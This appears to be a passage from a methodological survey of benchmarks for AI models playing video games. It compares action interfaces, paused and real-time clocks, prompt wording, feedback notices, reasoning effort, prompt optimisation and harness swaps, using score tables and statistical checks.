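With semantic actions, the GameWorld prompt for *OvO* lists nine commands, and the harness presses the keys for whichever one the model picks. The keyboard prompt lists the arrow keys and their effects, including the combination of up and right for jumping to the right. The model has to put both keys in the same reply. If it presses up in one step and right in the next, the character may jump on the spot and then run into a pit.

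The duration of an action limits where the character can stop. Suppose the character runs at 100 pixels per second and a pit is 35 pixels away. If every action lasts 0.5 seconds, one "move right" carries the character 50 pixels, past the edge, so it has to jump from where it stands. With actions of 0.1 seconds, three moves bring it within 5 pixels of the edge. A PlayerBench model could cover the same distance with a single hold of 0.3 seconds, but it would have to estimate both the distance and the running speed. If it left out the duration, the harness would tap the key for 0.05 seconds and the character would move only 5 pixels. Training can teach such holds, since Jiang and colleagues build many of their demonstrations from timed logs of key presses.

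GameWorld and PlayerBench explain the controls in the prompt, so a model that misses a jump there has usually chosen or timed the action badly. In PlaySuite, the model may not have found the jump key. Listing the controls does not always help. In the game *Goob*, Gemma-3's output stated that the instructions called for the arrow keys, but the model kept pressing "d" while the character made no progress. PlaySuite's scores do not isolate the effect of having to discover the controls, because the games that list their controls differ from the rest in other ways too.

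### Semantic actions against keyboard and mouse

Ouyang and colleagues ran five models on all 170 GameWorld tasks through both interfaces. With either interface, the model gave one command per step, and the harness converted it into the same kinds of low-level key and mouse events.

| Model | Progress / success, semantic actions | Progress / success, keyboard and mouse | Change in progress with semantic actions |
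|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% / 20.6% | 38.3% / 19.4% | +1.0 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.0% / 20.0% | 39.8% / 20.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.4% / 16.5% | 33.6% / 15.9% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8% / 13.5% | 31.4% / 14.1% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.6% / 12.4% | 30.8% / 12.9% | −0.2 |

Semantic actions raised progress by an average of only 0.2 points over keyboard and mouse commands. The two models with the smallest differences in the table also scored about the same when each was run ten times with each type of action. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 30.1% with semantic actions and 30.4% with keyboard and mouse commands, and Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 30.7% and 30.9%. With this many runs, any true difference for these two models is probably no more than about one point.

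The interface may still matter in particular games. In *Minesweeper*, the semantic interface lets the model name a cell, such as "a1", while the mouse interface requires click coordinates. On the seven puzzle games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 51.5% progress with semantic actions and 43.8% with keyboard and mouse commands, but Seed-1.8 did worse with semantic actions, at 48.7% compared with 52.0%. These are single runs of 35 tasks, so the puzzle results alone cannot show that either interface is better.

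*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a smaller comparison. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on four games with both types of control. The average score was 50.5 out of 100 with semantic actions and 33.5 with keyboard and mouse commands. The table shows the scores for each game, along with those of a player that chose valid actions at random.

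| Game | Models, semantic actions | Models, keyboard and mouse | Random play, semantic / keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tic-Tac-Toe* | 78.1 | 72.5 | 30.4 / 26.3 |
| *Angry Birds* | 49.1 | 19.0 | 7.4 / 0.0 |
| *Slay the Spire* | 21.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| *Plants vs. Zombies* | 53.1 | 37.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Giving the models a list of sensible actions raised their scores by 30 points in *Angry Birds*, where the player launches birds at structures, but by less than 6 in *Tic-Tac-Toe*. Random play also improved in *Angry Birds*, from 0.0 to 7.4, so the list can raise the score without better decisions. The models gained about four times as much, so they must also have chosen among the listed actions better than chance.

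Pointing is a likely reason the two studies differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the lower keyboard-and-mouse scores to the difficulty of turning a plan into precise screen coordinates. In many GameWorld games, the keyboard interface requires no pointing and the prompt explains what each key does. In *Stack*, for example, the model chooses between "wait" and "drop block" in one interface and between waiting and pressing the space bar in the other. The hard part is timing the drop, which is equally difficult in both interfaces.

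Older models had particular trouble with the mouse. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a practice game that required dragging ten circles along marked paths. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed one circle and the other four managed none. One of the researchers completed the game through the same interface, so the task was possible. The two larger comparisons also tested different models. Ouyang and colleagues used both interfaces only for models with built-in support for computer use, and GPT-4o, for example, may not have comparable support. The *GameVerse* result is therefore weak evidence about how well current frontier models handle a mouse.

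Semantic actions also have practical drawbacks. Someone has to write the list of actions for each game, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge makes their suite harder to extend and which would be a huge task for PlaySuite's 5,734 games. The list also gives the model information that a new player might have to discover, such as that the character can slide if one command is called "slide right". Keyboard and mouse commands work across almost all computer games and are closer to what a person does, but a low score with them can reflect poor control as well as poor strategy.

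### The cost of an invalid reply

GameWorld records replies with no usable command separately from commands the game does not allow, such as "craft a workbench" when that action is not on the list, or a mouse click in a keyboard-only game.

Fifteen of the 18 combinations of model and interface had invalid rates below 0.1%. GLM-4.6V, the worst, failed to give a usable command in 7.6% of its replies and gave a forbidden one in another 0.7%. Qwen3-VL-30B had an invalid rate of 2.7% with semantic actions and less than 0.1% with keyboard and mouse commands, but it made almost the same progress with both. A few invalid replies per hundred can therefore leave the average score almost unchanged.

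The effect of an invalid reply depends on the harness. PlayerBench counts it as a step, so a model that failed as often as GLM-4.6V would lose about eight of its 100 steps in a full run. AtariBench substitutes "do nothing", which takes up only 1/300 of a run if it lasts as long as any other action. But even a short pause can be harmful when a projectile is about to hit the player.

Harnesses also differ in how strictly they parse replies. GameWorld's harness accepts "left" for the left arrow key, and it can replace a forbidden key with an allowed one that has the same meaning. A stricter harness would count the same replies as invalid, so invalid-action rates from different suites are not directly comparable.

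### One action per reply or several

Fu and colleagues tested how many actions a reply should contain, using two models and four Atari games. They allowed exactly one action per reply, one to five, or the default one to ten. The table gives the average score over ten runs, with its standard error.

| Model and game | 1 action | 1–5 actions | 1–10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, *Air Raid* | 295.0 ± 33.3 | 340.0 ± 36.7 | 300.0 ± 31.0 |
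| Gemini 3 Flash, *Breakout* | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *Fishing Derby* | −6.6 ± 2.1 | −8.4 ± 1.7 | −7.2 ± 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *Pac-Man* | 17.4 ± 4.0 | 13.6 ± 3.1 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, *Air Raid* | 175.0 ± 18.3 | 265.0 ± 39.8 | 217.5 ± 41.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, *Breakout* | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, *Fishing Derby* | −10.2 ± 0.8 | −9.8 ± 0.6 | −8.0 ± 0.8 |
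| GPT-5.4 Mini, *Pac-Man* | 12.4 ± 1.5 | 11.9 ± 1.3 | 13.9 ± 1.8 |

Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between the default and either shorter setting for seven of the eight model-game pairs. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash in *Breakout*, which scored 4.6 with single actions and 3.7 with the default. They suggest that finer control helps in games that need precise timing, which is plausible because a model that sees every frame can correct the paddle more often. However, GPT-5.4 Mini's average in *Breakout* was slightly lower with single actions.

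The one significant result could also be due to chance. Fu and colleagues compared the default with two shorter settings for eight pairs, making 16 comparisons, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the settings made no difference, 16 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce 0.8 false positives on average.

Ten runs can also miss large effects. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 42.5 points more in *Air Raid* with the default than with single actions. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is

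$$\sqrt{18.3^2 + 41.2^2} \approx 45$$

A rough 95% interval therefore runs from −46 to +131 points, so the default could lower the single-action score by a quarter or raise it by three quarters. The experiment rules out very large effects in some of the games, but it does not show that the number of actions is unimportant.

Changing the number of actions per turn also changes how much play time the frame history covers. The AtariBench prompt includes the three most recent turns, which cover 0.3 seconds of play with one action per turn and up to three seconds with the default. A benefit from more frequent decisions could therefore hide a loss from the shorter record of motion, or the other way round. Keeping the history at a fixed number of seconds would separate the two effects.

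The limit is also only a maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged a little over two actions per reply, and if the two models in this experiment used as few, the default was closer to single actions than its name suggests. Sending two actions per reply still saves money because it halves the number of calls.

PlaySuite offers a larger test of how often a model should act. When Varghese and colleagues repeated the PyWeek test at three decisions per second, nine times the original rate, the average score rose by about 7%, from 0.862 to 0.926. Infrequent control was therefore not the main obstacle for these models.

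### Reaction time with and without pauses

If *Assault* keeps running while a model takes two seconds to reply, even a good decision about a projectile that arrives in 0.2 seconds comes 1.8 seconds too late.

Pausing the game removes the delay from computing the reply, but some delay remains. Suppose that each reply contains $n$ actions lasting $d$ seconds each. A projectile that appears just after a screenshot stays out of the model's sight until the harness has executed them all, so the longest possible delay in game time is

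$$R_{\text{paused}} = nd$$

If a model sends one AtariBench action per reply, the game advances 0.1 seconds between replies, which leaves the player another 0.1 seconds to dodge a projectile that arrives in 0.2 seconds. If it sends ten actions, the game advances one second, five times as long as the projectile takes to arrive. With GameWorld's longer actions, a model could not reliably dodge such a projectile even with the game paused. Fast games therefore need short actions as well as pauses.

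In real-time play, the model also needs $L$ seconds to compute each reply. If the projectile appears just after a screenshot, the model first finishes its reply to the old screen, the harness executes that reply, and the model then needs another $L$ seconds to respond to the new screen:

$$R_{\text{real-time}} = nd + 2L$$

If a model takes two seconds to reply and each reply gives a single action of 0.1 seconds, its reaction to a projectile can be delayed by up to 4.1 seconds. The delay is still two seconds if the projectile appears just before a screenshot. With delays this long, a model can survive only by predicting danger or staying out of its way.

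### Scores in paused and real-time play

VideoGameBench was an early attempt to measure how much these delays hurt performance. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues had five models play ten commercial games from the 1990s in real time, and then three of the ten in a paused version called VideoGameBench Lite. The score was the share of the game the model finished, judged by the last checkpoint it reached. Each model had one run per game.

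Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.48% in real time and 1.6% in the paused version. Both scores come from reaching the same checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*. The paused score is about three times higher because it averages that result over three games instead of ten.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 provide better evidence that pausing helped. Both missed the *Kirby* checkpoint in real time but reached it in the paused game. The remaining two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached no checkpoint in any of the three games, with or without pauses. Slow replies were a problem for these early 2025 models, but removing the delay was far from enough for them to finish a game.

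Ouyang and colleagues tested two models on GameWorld-RT, a real-time version of GameWorld with the same 100-action limit. The paused scores below are averages over ten runs.

| Model and interface | Paused: progress / success | Real-time: progress / success | Seconds per step in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, semantic | 30.7% / 12.5% | 32.9% / 15.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, keyboard and mouse | 30.9% / 12.7% | 33.0% / 15.6% | 2.4 |
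| Qwen3-VL-235B, semantic | 30.1% / 13.6% | 34.0% / 16.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, keyboard and mouse | 30.4% / 13.8% | 33.2% / 17.1% | 6.2 |

The real-time scores are higher despite the delays because the game continues during each reply, so the same 100 actions cover much more game time. At 6.2 seconds per step, they cover about 620 seconds, compared with 20 to 50 seconds in the paused version. A runner can travel farther in that time, and a player who dies can restart more often without losing the best progress so far. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two sets of scores.

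The same problem affects comparisons between models within GameWorld-RT. With keyboard and mouse commands, Qwen3-VL-30B takes 2.4 seconds per step, so its 100 actions cover about 240 seconds. The larger model makes slightly more progress, but it also gets more than twice as much game time because it is slower. Giving every model the same number of seconds would remove this advantage.

*GameVerse* also tests delays, and finds that slower reasoning models did better than faster models when the game paused for each reply but worse in real time. In *Plants vs. Zombies* with semantic actions, the slower models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-1.8, averaged about 85 with pauses and about 35 in real time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B, which reply without long reasoning, averaged between 49 and 57 across three timing conditions. The test covers one game with a few attempts per model, but the reversal is large.

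*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence by running the same models on 50 tasks under different clocks. Twenty are games and thirty are web tasks with time pressure, such as winning an auction before it closes. Runs end after a set amount of time in the game or on the website, so slow models do not get extra time as they do in GameWorld-RT. The harness replaces an invalid reply with "wait", but in real time the model also loses the seconds it spent producing that reply.

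In addition to paused and real-time play, the researchers used a token clock. It charges the model for each token it generates, including tokens of reasoning, at a fixed rate of 64 per second:

$$\Delta t = \frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{64}$$

A 64-token reply delays the action by one second and a 640-token reply delays it by ten, regardless of hardware speed.

| Model, high reasoning effort | Paused success | Token-clock success | Real-time success |
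|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The two models succeed equally often in paused play but lose more than half of their successes under the token clock. Most of the loss therefore does not come from the speed of the company's servers. Actual delays lower the scores further, but Gemini's drop from 34% to 24% could be chance, because a single run on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

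These results show that success in a paused environment can be a poor guide to success in a moving one. They do not measure the effect of pausing on games played from plain screenshots, because they cover web tasks as well as games and the harness marks the on-screen elements that the model can use.

Speed alone is also not enough for real-time play. Jev 1.13, which replies in less than a second, completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its real-time attempts, compared with 36% for the slower GPT-6 Astra. Longer reasoning raised success for all six models when the game was paused but had mixed effects in real time. A model playing in real time has to judge when further reasoning is worth the delay, and paused play does not test this.

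### Choosing a clock

In real-time play, a model's score depends on its speed as well as its decisions. Pausing the game while the model responds removes the effect of speed, which is most useful when a tester wants to know whether the model understands what is on the screen. Every model faces the same game, a busy server or slow connection does not lower the score, and later testers can repeat the experiment on different hardware. For the same reasons, a paused baseline is a good starting point for measuring what training adds to a model's decisions.

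A score from a paused game does not show that the model could play in real time, as people normally do, and comparing it with the scores of people who did gives the model an advantage. Pausing the game also removes the motion a player would see while thinking, so the tester has to decide how much of it to show. The paused games in *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) advance for 80 to 800 milliseconds at a time, depending on the game, and the model receives three to six frames from each interval. The live versions return the current frame while the clock keeps running.

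Real-time play is the better test for uses in which the environment keeps changing while the model generates a response, because a paused test leaves out the effects of that delay. In *DrivingBench* (2026), models drive a real Toyota Corolla that keeps moving while they generate the next command, as long as a motion command is active. The median time before a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for the fastest model, Astra, and 22.2 seconds for Fable. With Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the capture of the latest frame and the acceptance of the next command.

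A real-time score measures the whole system, including the hardware and the connection, so it can change when a company upgrades its servers. The token clock avoids this, but its rate affects the result, and a fixed rate ignores real differences in speed between models. Testers can separate poor decisions from late ones by running the same tasks both paused and in real time, with equal game time.

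## Controlled experiments on prompt wording, feedback and reasoning effort

A tester can word the prompt in many ways even after fixing the history, the action space and the clock. In experiments, adding a sentence, a field or a few examples has usually changed average scores only slightly, and asking untrained models to reason for longer has not reliably helped. Prompts that a program rewrites over many rounds of play can have much larger effects, but they also give the model information gained from playing the game.

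### Knowledge, aims and the form of the answer

The wording of a prompt can change what the model knows about a game, what it tries to achieve and how it has to answer. For example, a prompt for *Phoenix*, an Atari shooter in which enemies drop bombs on the player's ship, could explain what the fire button does, tell the model to put survival ahead of points, or require a written plan before every action. If the explanation raises the score, the model probably lacked a fact about the game. If the instruction to survive raises it, the model may have understood the game but pursued a goal other than the one the score rewards. If the written plan raises it, the model may have needed to reason more before choosing each action.

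Testers can also use wording to make a model's prior knowledge less useful. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six well-known games, including the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*, whose dialogue fans have posted online. Models whose output more closely resembled the fan transcripts tended to score higher. The 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* reports that this correlation disappeared when the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason. Because they made all three changes together, the test does not show which one mattered.

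### A survival warning in *Phoenix*

Fu and colleagues added a short warning to the *Phoenix* prompt. It combined facts about the game (bombs cost lives, and the game ends after three lost lives) with a new aim, which was to treat avoiding hits as "the top priority". Each run in this test lasted until the game was over. The researchers also sampled 100 reasoning traces per model and prompt and classified each as focused on points, focused on survival or neutral.

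| Model | Mean score, original prompt / with warning | Traces focused on points | Traces focused on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177.9 / 195.4 | 76 / 68 | 19 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 239.5 / 243.8 | 59 / 80 | 34 / 16 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the warning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more cautious and raised its score. However, the rise of 17.5 points may be noise. In a separate sample of 30 *Phoenix* runs under the same game-over rule, this model's mean score had a standard error of 19.5 points. If the warning test had 30 runs per prompt with the same spread, the standard error of the difference would be

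$$\sqrt{19.5^2 + 19.5^2} \approx 27.6$$

A rough 95% interval for the effect would then be −37 to +72 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 107 points, so a tester would need roughly 580 runs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 17.5 points. The rise of 4.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro is even weaker evidence of an effect.

The strategy counts also give little evidence that the warning worked as intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash had six more survival-focused traces out of 100, which is within the range of chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 18 fewer, which would be unlikely by chance if the traces were independent. The clearest change in the experiment was therefore that Pro's stated reasoning focused on survival less often after the warning. A tester cannot assume that an instruction will affect every model as intended, or that it will shift them all in the same direction.

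### Why a fixed time window helps

Suppose a bold player earns 6 points per second and survives for 30 seconds, while a cautious one earns 4 points per second and survives for 60. If the game ends at the first death, the cautious player wins by 240 points to 180. If both play for exactly 30 seconds, restarting after any early death, the bold player wins by 180 to 120. A prompt sentence that makes a model more cautious could therefore raise its score under the first rule and lower it under the second.

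This is partly why Fu and colleagues chose the 30-second window. The table shows the average scores and the reduced spread mentioned earlier, all for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Game | Rule | Runs | Mean ± standard error | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demon Attack* | Until game over | 30 | 70.0 ± 6.6 | 36.3 | 52% |
| *Demon Attack* | 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 ± 4.3 | 13.7 | 33% |
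| *Phoenix* | Until game over | 30 | 171.3 ± 19.5 | 106.6 | 62% |
| *Phoenix* | 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 ± 27.4 | 86.6 | 44% |

There is good evidence that scores became less spread out in *Demon Attack*, where the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell to about a seventh. Part of that fall reflects the lower average score, but the spread also shrank relative to the mean. In *Phoenix* the variance fell by only a third, and samples of 30 and 10 runs would often differ that much by chance.

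The fixed window makes survival less valuable, but prompt wording can still affect the score. A model that dies now loses little more than the time needed to get back into play, so a prompt that stresses survival could distract it from earning points. Fu and colleagues published the warning test only for the game-over rule, so the claim that the window reduces sensitivity to such warnings rests on the argument about survival time, not a direct comparison.

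### Telling the model that it scored or lost a life

In an ablation with four games, two models and ten runs per setting, Fu and colleagues removed AtariBench's notices about points and lost lives. They kept the past frames and actions, and still selected extra clips from turns when the score changed. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with / without notices | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with / without notices |
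|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 2.3 ± 0.3 / 1.5 ± 0.3 | 4.5 ± 0.2 / 4.7 ± 0.3 |
| *Air Raid* | 255.0 ± 45.3 / 282.5 ± 30.1 | 225.0 ± 23.9 / 215.0 ± 29.6 |
| *Pac-Man* | 18.0 ± 3.6 / 18.0 ± 2.6 | 31.6 ± 5.4 / 26.7 ± 3.1 |
| *Fishing Derby* | −9.0 ± 1.3 / −11.8 ± 0.2 | −8.4 ± 1.8 / −8.6 ± 1.4 |

The notices significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Breakout* and *Fishing Derby* but made no detectable difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro in any game. The researchers did not correct for making eight comparisons, but if the notices had no effect, eight independent tests would produce two or more significant results only about 6% of the time.

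The reasoning traces from *Breakout* make it more plausible that a notice that a new life has begun has a real effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash pressed the button to serve the next ball when it received the notice, but without it the model could stall, sometimes finishing the 30 seconds with a score of 0 or 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with or without the notice, which suggests that it could usually infer what had happened from the frames.

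Text feedback can therefore change the apparent gap between two models. In *Breakout*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2.2 points with the notices and by 3.2 without them. Removing the notices makes the game a stricter test of reading the screen and less like a test of choosing actions once the model knows what happened. The ablation may understate the value of feedback, because the prompt still hinted at which turns had scored by placing their clips under a separate heading.

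Outdated notices can also mislead a model. In one run of *Assault*, GPT-5.4 Mini earned points with an upward shot and kept firing upward after the remaining enemy had moved out of its line of fire, because it took the earlier notice as a sign that its shots were hitting.

To estimate how common such errors were, Fu and colleagues had a model judge review 240 turns from four models. The judge attributed 15 of the 67 failures by the two weaker models to outdated text that conflicted with the screen, compared with 2 of 41 for the two stronger ones. These counts include any kind of past text, not just notices. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that gained most clearly from feedback, accounted for 10 of the 15 cases.

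### A strategy field and worked examples

The standard PlaySuite prompt already asks for an observation and some reasoning before each action. Varghese and colleagues tested two additions with the eight general-purpose models that share this prompt. The first was a "Strategy" field, in which the model had to describe its overall plan for the game. The second was a set of three worked examples of a good reply: clicking "Start" in a menu, pressing the key that a game's instructions give for interacting with objects, and trying a jump after repeated attempts to move right had failed. The scores below are averages on the suite's 0-to-4 scale.

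| Addition | PyWeek, without / with | itch.io subset, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy field | 0.785 / 0.747 | 0.538 / 0.535 |
| Three worked examples | 0.789 / 0.720 | 0.538 / 0.504 |

The strategy field lowered the average by 5% on PyWeek and left it almost unchanged on itch.io. The examples lowered it by 9% on PyWeek and 6% on itch.io. The PyWeek scores without an addition differ slightly between the two comparisons because each comparison includes only the game-model pairs that have results for both prompts.

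Requiring a separate statement of strategy at every step did not help these models, but this does not show that planning is useless, since they could already plan in the reasoning field. Replies were limited to 512 tokens and the action came last, so any extra text also increased the risk of reaching the limit before giving an action. All runs included three past interactions, which lowered most of these models' scores, and the additions might have had different effects without that history.

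The loss from the examples is more surprising, because they demonstrate the format and flexibility that the prompt asks for. Models may have done worse because they copied details that did not fit the current game, such as the coordinates of the "Start" button or the key for interacting with objects. Varghese and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by changing the keys and coordinates in the examples and checking whether the models' actions changed with them.

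Worked examples also change what the score measures. Researchers call a prompt with a few examples "few-shot", and a score from such a prompt is not strictly zero-shot, even if the examples come from games outside the test. A tester who gives examples to one model but not another is therefore helping them in different ways.

### More reasoning before each action

Many current models have a setting that controls how much they reason before replying. In AtariBench, higher reasoning effort did not consistently raise scores and sometimes lowered them, even though more reasoning could help a model plan several moves ahead.

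Jiang and colleagues tested two untrained open-weight Qwen models with thinking off and on, and two proprietary models at low and medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Change in setting | PlayerBench progress | GameWorld progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off → on | 12.7% → 15.9% | 27.3% → 26.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off → on | 16.2% → 14.3% | 28.7% → 30.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low → medium | 62.7% → 62.1% | Not tested |
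| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low → medium | 58.9% → 62.0% | 65.5% → 65.6% |

None of the seven changes exceeds 3.2 points. If single runs of these models vary as much as those of the trained agents, which have a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points. All seven changes could therefore be due to chance, but they could still affect a ranking. Qwen3.5-9B beats the 4B model on PlayerBench with thinking off and loses to it with thinking on, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 3.8 points at low effort to 0.1 at medium.

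The small effect is specific to models without training on gameplay. After such training, thinking improved both Qwen models on both suites.

The weak effect in untrained models may be because reasoning cannot correct a misread screen. Fu and colleagues examined 50 failed turns by GPT-5.4 at high effort and 50 at low effort, again with a model judge. Planning errors by a model that had read the situation largely correctly accounted for 12 failures at low effort and three at high effort. Errors about where things were or how they were moving accounted for 29 at low effort and 37 at high effort. At both settings, about 70% of these errors led to a wrong action.

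One would expect this pattern if extra reasoning improved plans but did not reduce errors about position and motion. However, the sample contains only failed turns, so it shows what share of the failures each kind of error made up, not how often each kind occurred overall. High effort might have reduced planning errors, increased misreadings or done both.

When Fu and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about short sequences of Atari frames, more reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points for two models and lowered it by 2 to 4 points for three. With 300 answers per setting, changes of this size could be due to chance.

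The gains from longer reasoning in the paused version of Realtime-Bench fit this explanation. Its web tasks and marked on-screen elements make the screen easier to read, so planning is probably a larger part of the problem than in Atari games.

### One fixed template for every model

Since wording can affect scores, testers need a policy for choosing a prompt that is fair to every model. The simplest is to use one fixed template. Ouyang and colleagues do this in GameWorld, where every prompt has sections for the game's rules, the player's role and controls, the task, and the output format. Only the details of the game and the task change between experiments.

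Even this template varies between models, because its output section has to match the way each model issues commands. GPT-5.2 is asked for a short rationale, while the Qwen3-VL open-weight models are allowed only "a very short sentence" of thinking. UI-TARS, a model built to operate computers, also receives sample commands, such as pressing "w" and "d" together to jump right. The template therefore controls the information and goals given to the models better than it controls how they answer.

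Models given the same template also wrote very different amounts before acting. Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning averaged 908 output tokens per step and made 36.0% progress, while GPT-5.2 averaged 39 tokens and made 40.6%. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show the effect of reasoning on progress.

A fixed template takes little work to set up and is easy to publish and reuse, but it favours models that happen to respond well to its wording. The repeated GameWorld runs described earlier all used the same wording, so they cannot reveal this bias. Their small spread, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points of progress, shows that the score is repeatable with that prompt, but not how much it would change if someone else had written the prompt.

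### Optimising the prompt

Hu and colleagues instead try to make scores less dependent on the first draft. They found that scores could differ by more than one standard deviation even between prompts that people had written with care. Their method has two stages:

1. They write a prompt in a common format, with the states, actions and rewards from recent turns, a reflection on the play so far, and the current state.
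2. They pass it to DSPy, a software library for improving prompts automatically. An optimiser called SIMBA plays the game with the prompt, revises the prompt according to the reward and repeats the process.

For each game, they then select the prompt with the best average score across all the models tested. In *2048*, optimisation reduced the variance between starting prompts by 33.8% to 63.5% over three runs. If these figures refer to statistical variance, the standard deviation fell by only 19% to 40%, so much of the sensitivity to wording remained. A related paper, *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), reports that the same method raised average scores across models and games.

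The prompt with the best average score across models can still put an individual model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models both score 40 with prompt A, while with prompt B one scores 60 and the other 25. The tester would choose prompt B for its higher average of 42.5, even though the second model scores 15 points lower with it. A model released after the prompt was chosen is also at a disadvantage, because its results did not influence the choice.

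Optimising prompts separately for each model would avoid this problem, but the score would then depend on how much time and money the tester spent on each one. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, show how much this kind of optimisation can improve a prompt. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, on five kinds of task in BabyAI, a grid world that the harness describes to the model in text. Using a second set of prompts, the same model analysed episodes of play, identified what had gone wrong or right, and proposed a revision to the playing prompt. The program accepted a revision only if it improved results on two sets of episodes, and the researchers scored the final prompts on 120 new episodes.

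In the hardest task, where the player has to put one object next to another, a standard agent with a single prompt never succeeded. The same model succeeded in up to 72.5% of episodes when the prompts were optimised and the work was split between one call that described the scene and another that chose the action. Before its prompts were optimised, the split agent also scored close to zero. Across all five tasks, the best optimised version of the split agent raised average success from 65.5% to 79.2%, even though its starting prompt already included advice on navigation and on when a task counts as complete.

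These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best of several versions of the method. The test also did not involve screenshots, and a better prompt may help less when the main difficulty is seeing where things are. Still, the result shows that a score of zero with one prompt can be a poor estimate of what a model can do without any change to its parameters.

It also shows why an optimised prompt complicates the idea of an untrained baseline. Fernandes and colleagues gave the analysing and revising steps a description of the game's physics that they withheld from the player. That knowledge and lessons from earlier episodes could reach the player through the revised prompt. The model had no added training, but the whole system had been fitted to the game. A score with such a prompt shows how far a general-purpose model can get with preparation for a particular game, while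 a score with a fixed template is closer to what it can do on a game that nobody has prepared it for.

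## Comparisons of whole harnesses, and single long playthroughs

The experiments so far mostly changed one part of a setup at a time. Testers also compare whole harnesses, which can differ in history, actions, prompt and memory at once. Switching harnesses can change results a lot and reorder the models, but it is harder to tell which part was responsible.

### What a harness swap can measure

Let $Y(m, h)$ be the score of model $m$ with harness $h$. The effect of replacing harness A with harness B is

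$$E(m) = Y(m, B) - Y(m, A)$$

The difference in score between two harnesses is the total effect of everything that differs between them. A gain of 10 points could come from a better history that adds 15 points and a worse action format that subtracts 5. The parts can also depend on each other. For example, asking a model to write notes helps only if the harness includes those notes in later prompts.

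To separate the effects of two parts, testers need four conditions: neither part, each one alone, and both. With five parts, they need 32. Testers who pay for every model call rarely run that many, so they often compare only the two complete programs.

If $E(m)$ is the same for every model, the swap raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking. To find out whether the ranking changes, a tester has to run several models with both harnesses.

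### Six models with two harnesses

Jiang and colleagues ran six models on all 170 GameWorld tasks, once with the PlayerBench harness and once with GameWorld's own. Both runs used the same scoring and 100-step limit.

| Model | Progress, PlayerBench harness | Progress, GameWorld harness | Change | Success, PlayerBench / GameWorld harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.5% | 64.3% | −1.2 | 47.6% / 42.9% |
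| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.3% | 71.8% | +7.5 | 44.1% / 54.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.6% | 34.5% | −14.1 | 25.9% / 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.7% | 49.7% | +2.0 | 25.3% / 27.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.4% | 52.0% | +7.6 | 22.4% / 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.3% | 34.7% | +0.4 | 15.3% / 14.1% |

The average change is only 0.4 points, so neither harness is better overall. But 5 of the 15 pairs of models change order. GLM-5.3-Flash drops from third place to last, and GPT-6.1 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5.5.

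Some of these reversals are more certain than others. Given the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. GLM's loss is four times that size, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gains of GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-Flash are about twice that size, and the other three changes are well below it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 1.2 points with the PlayerBench harness, so the two may be equally good with it.

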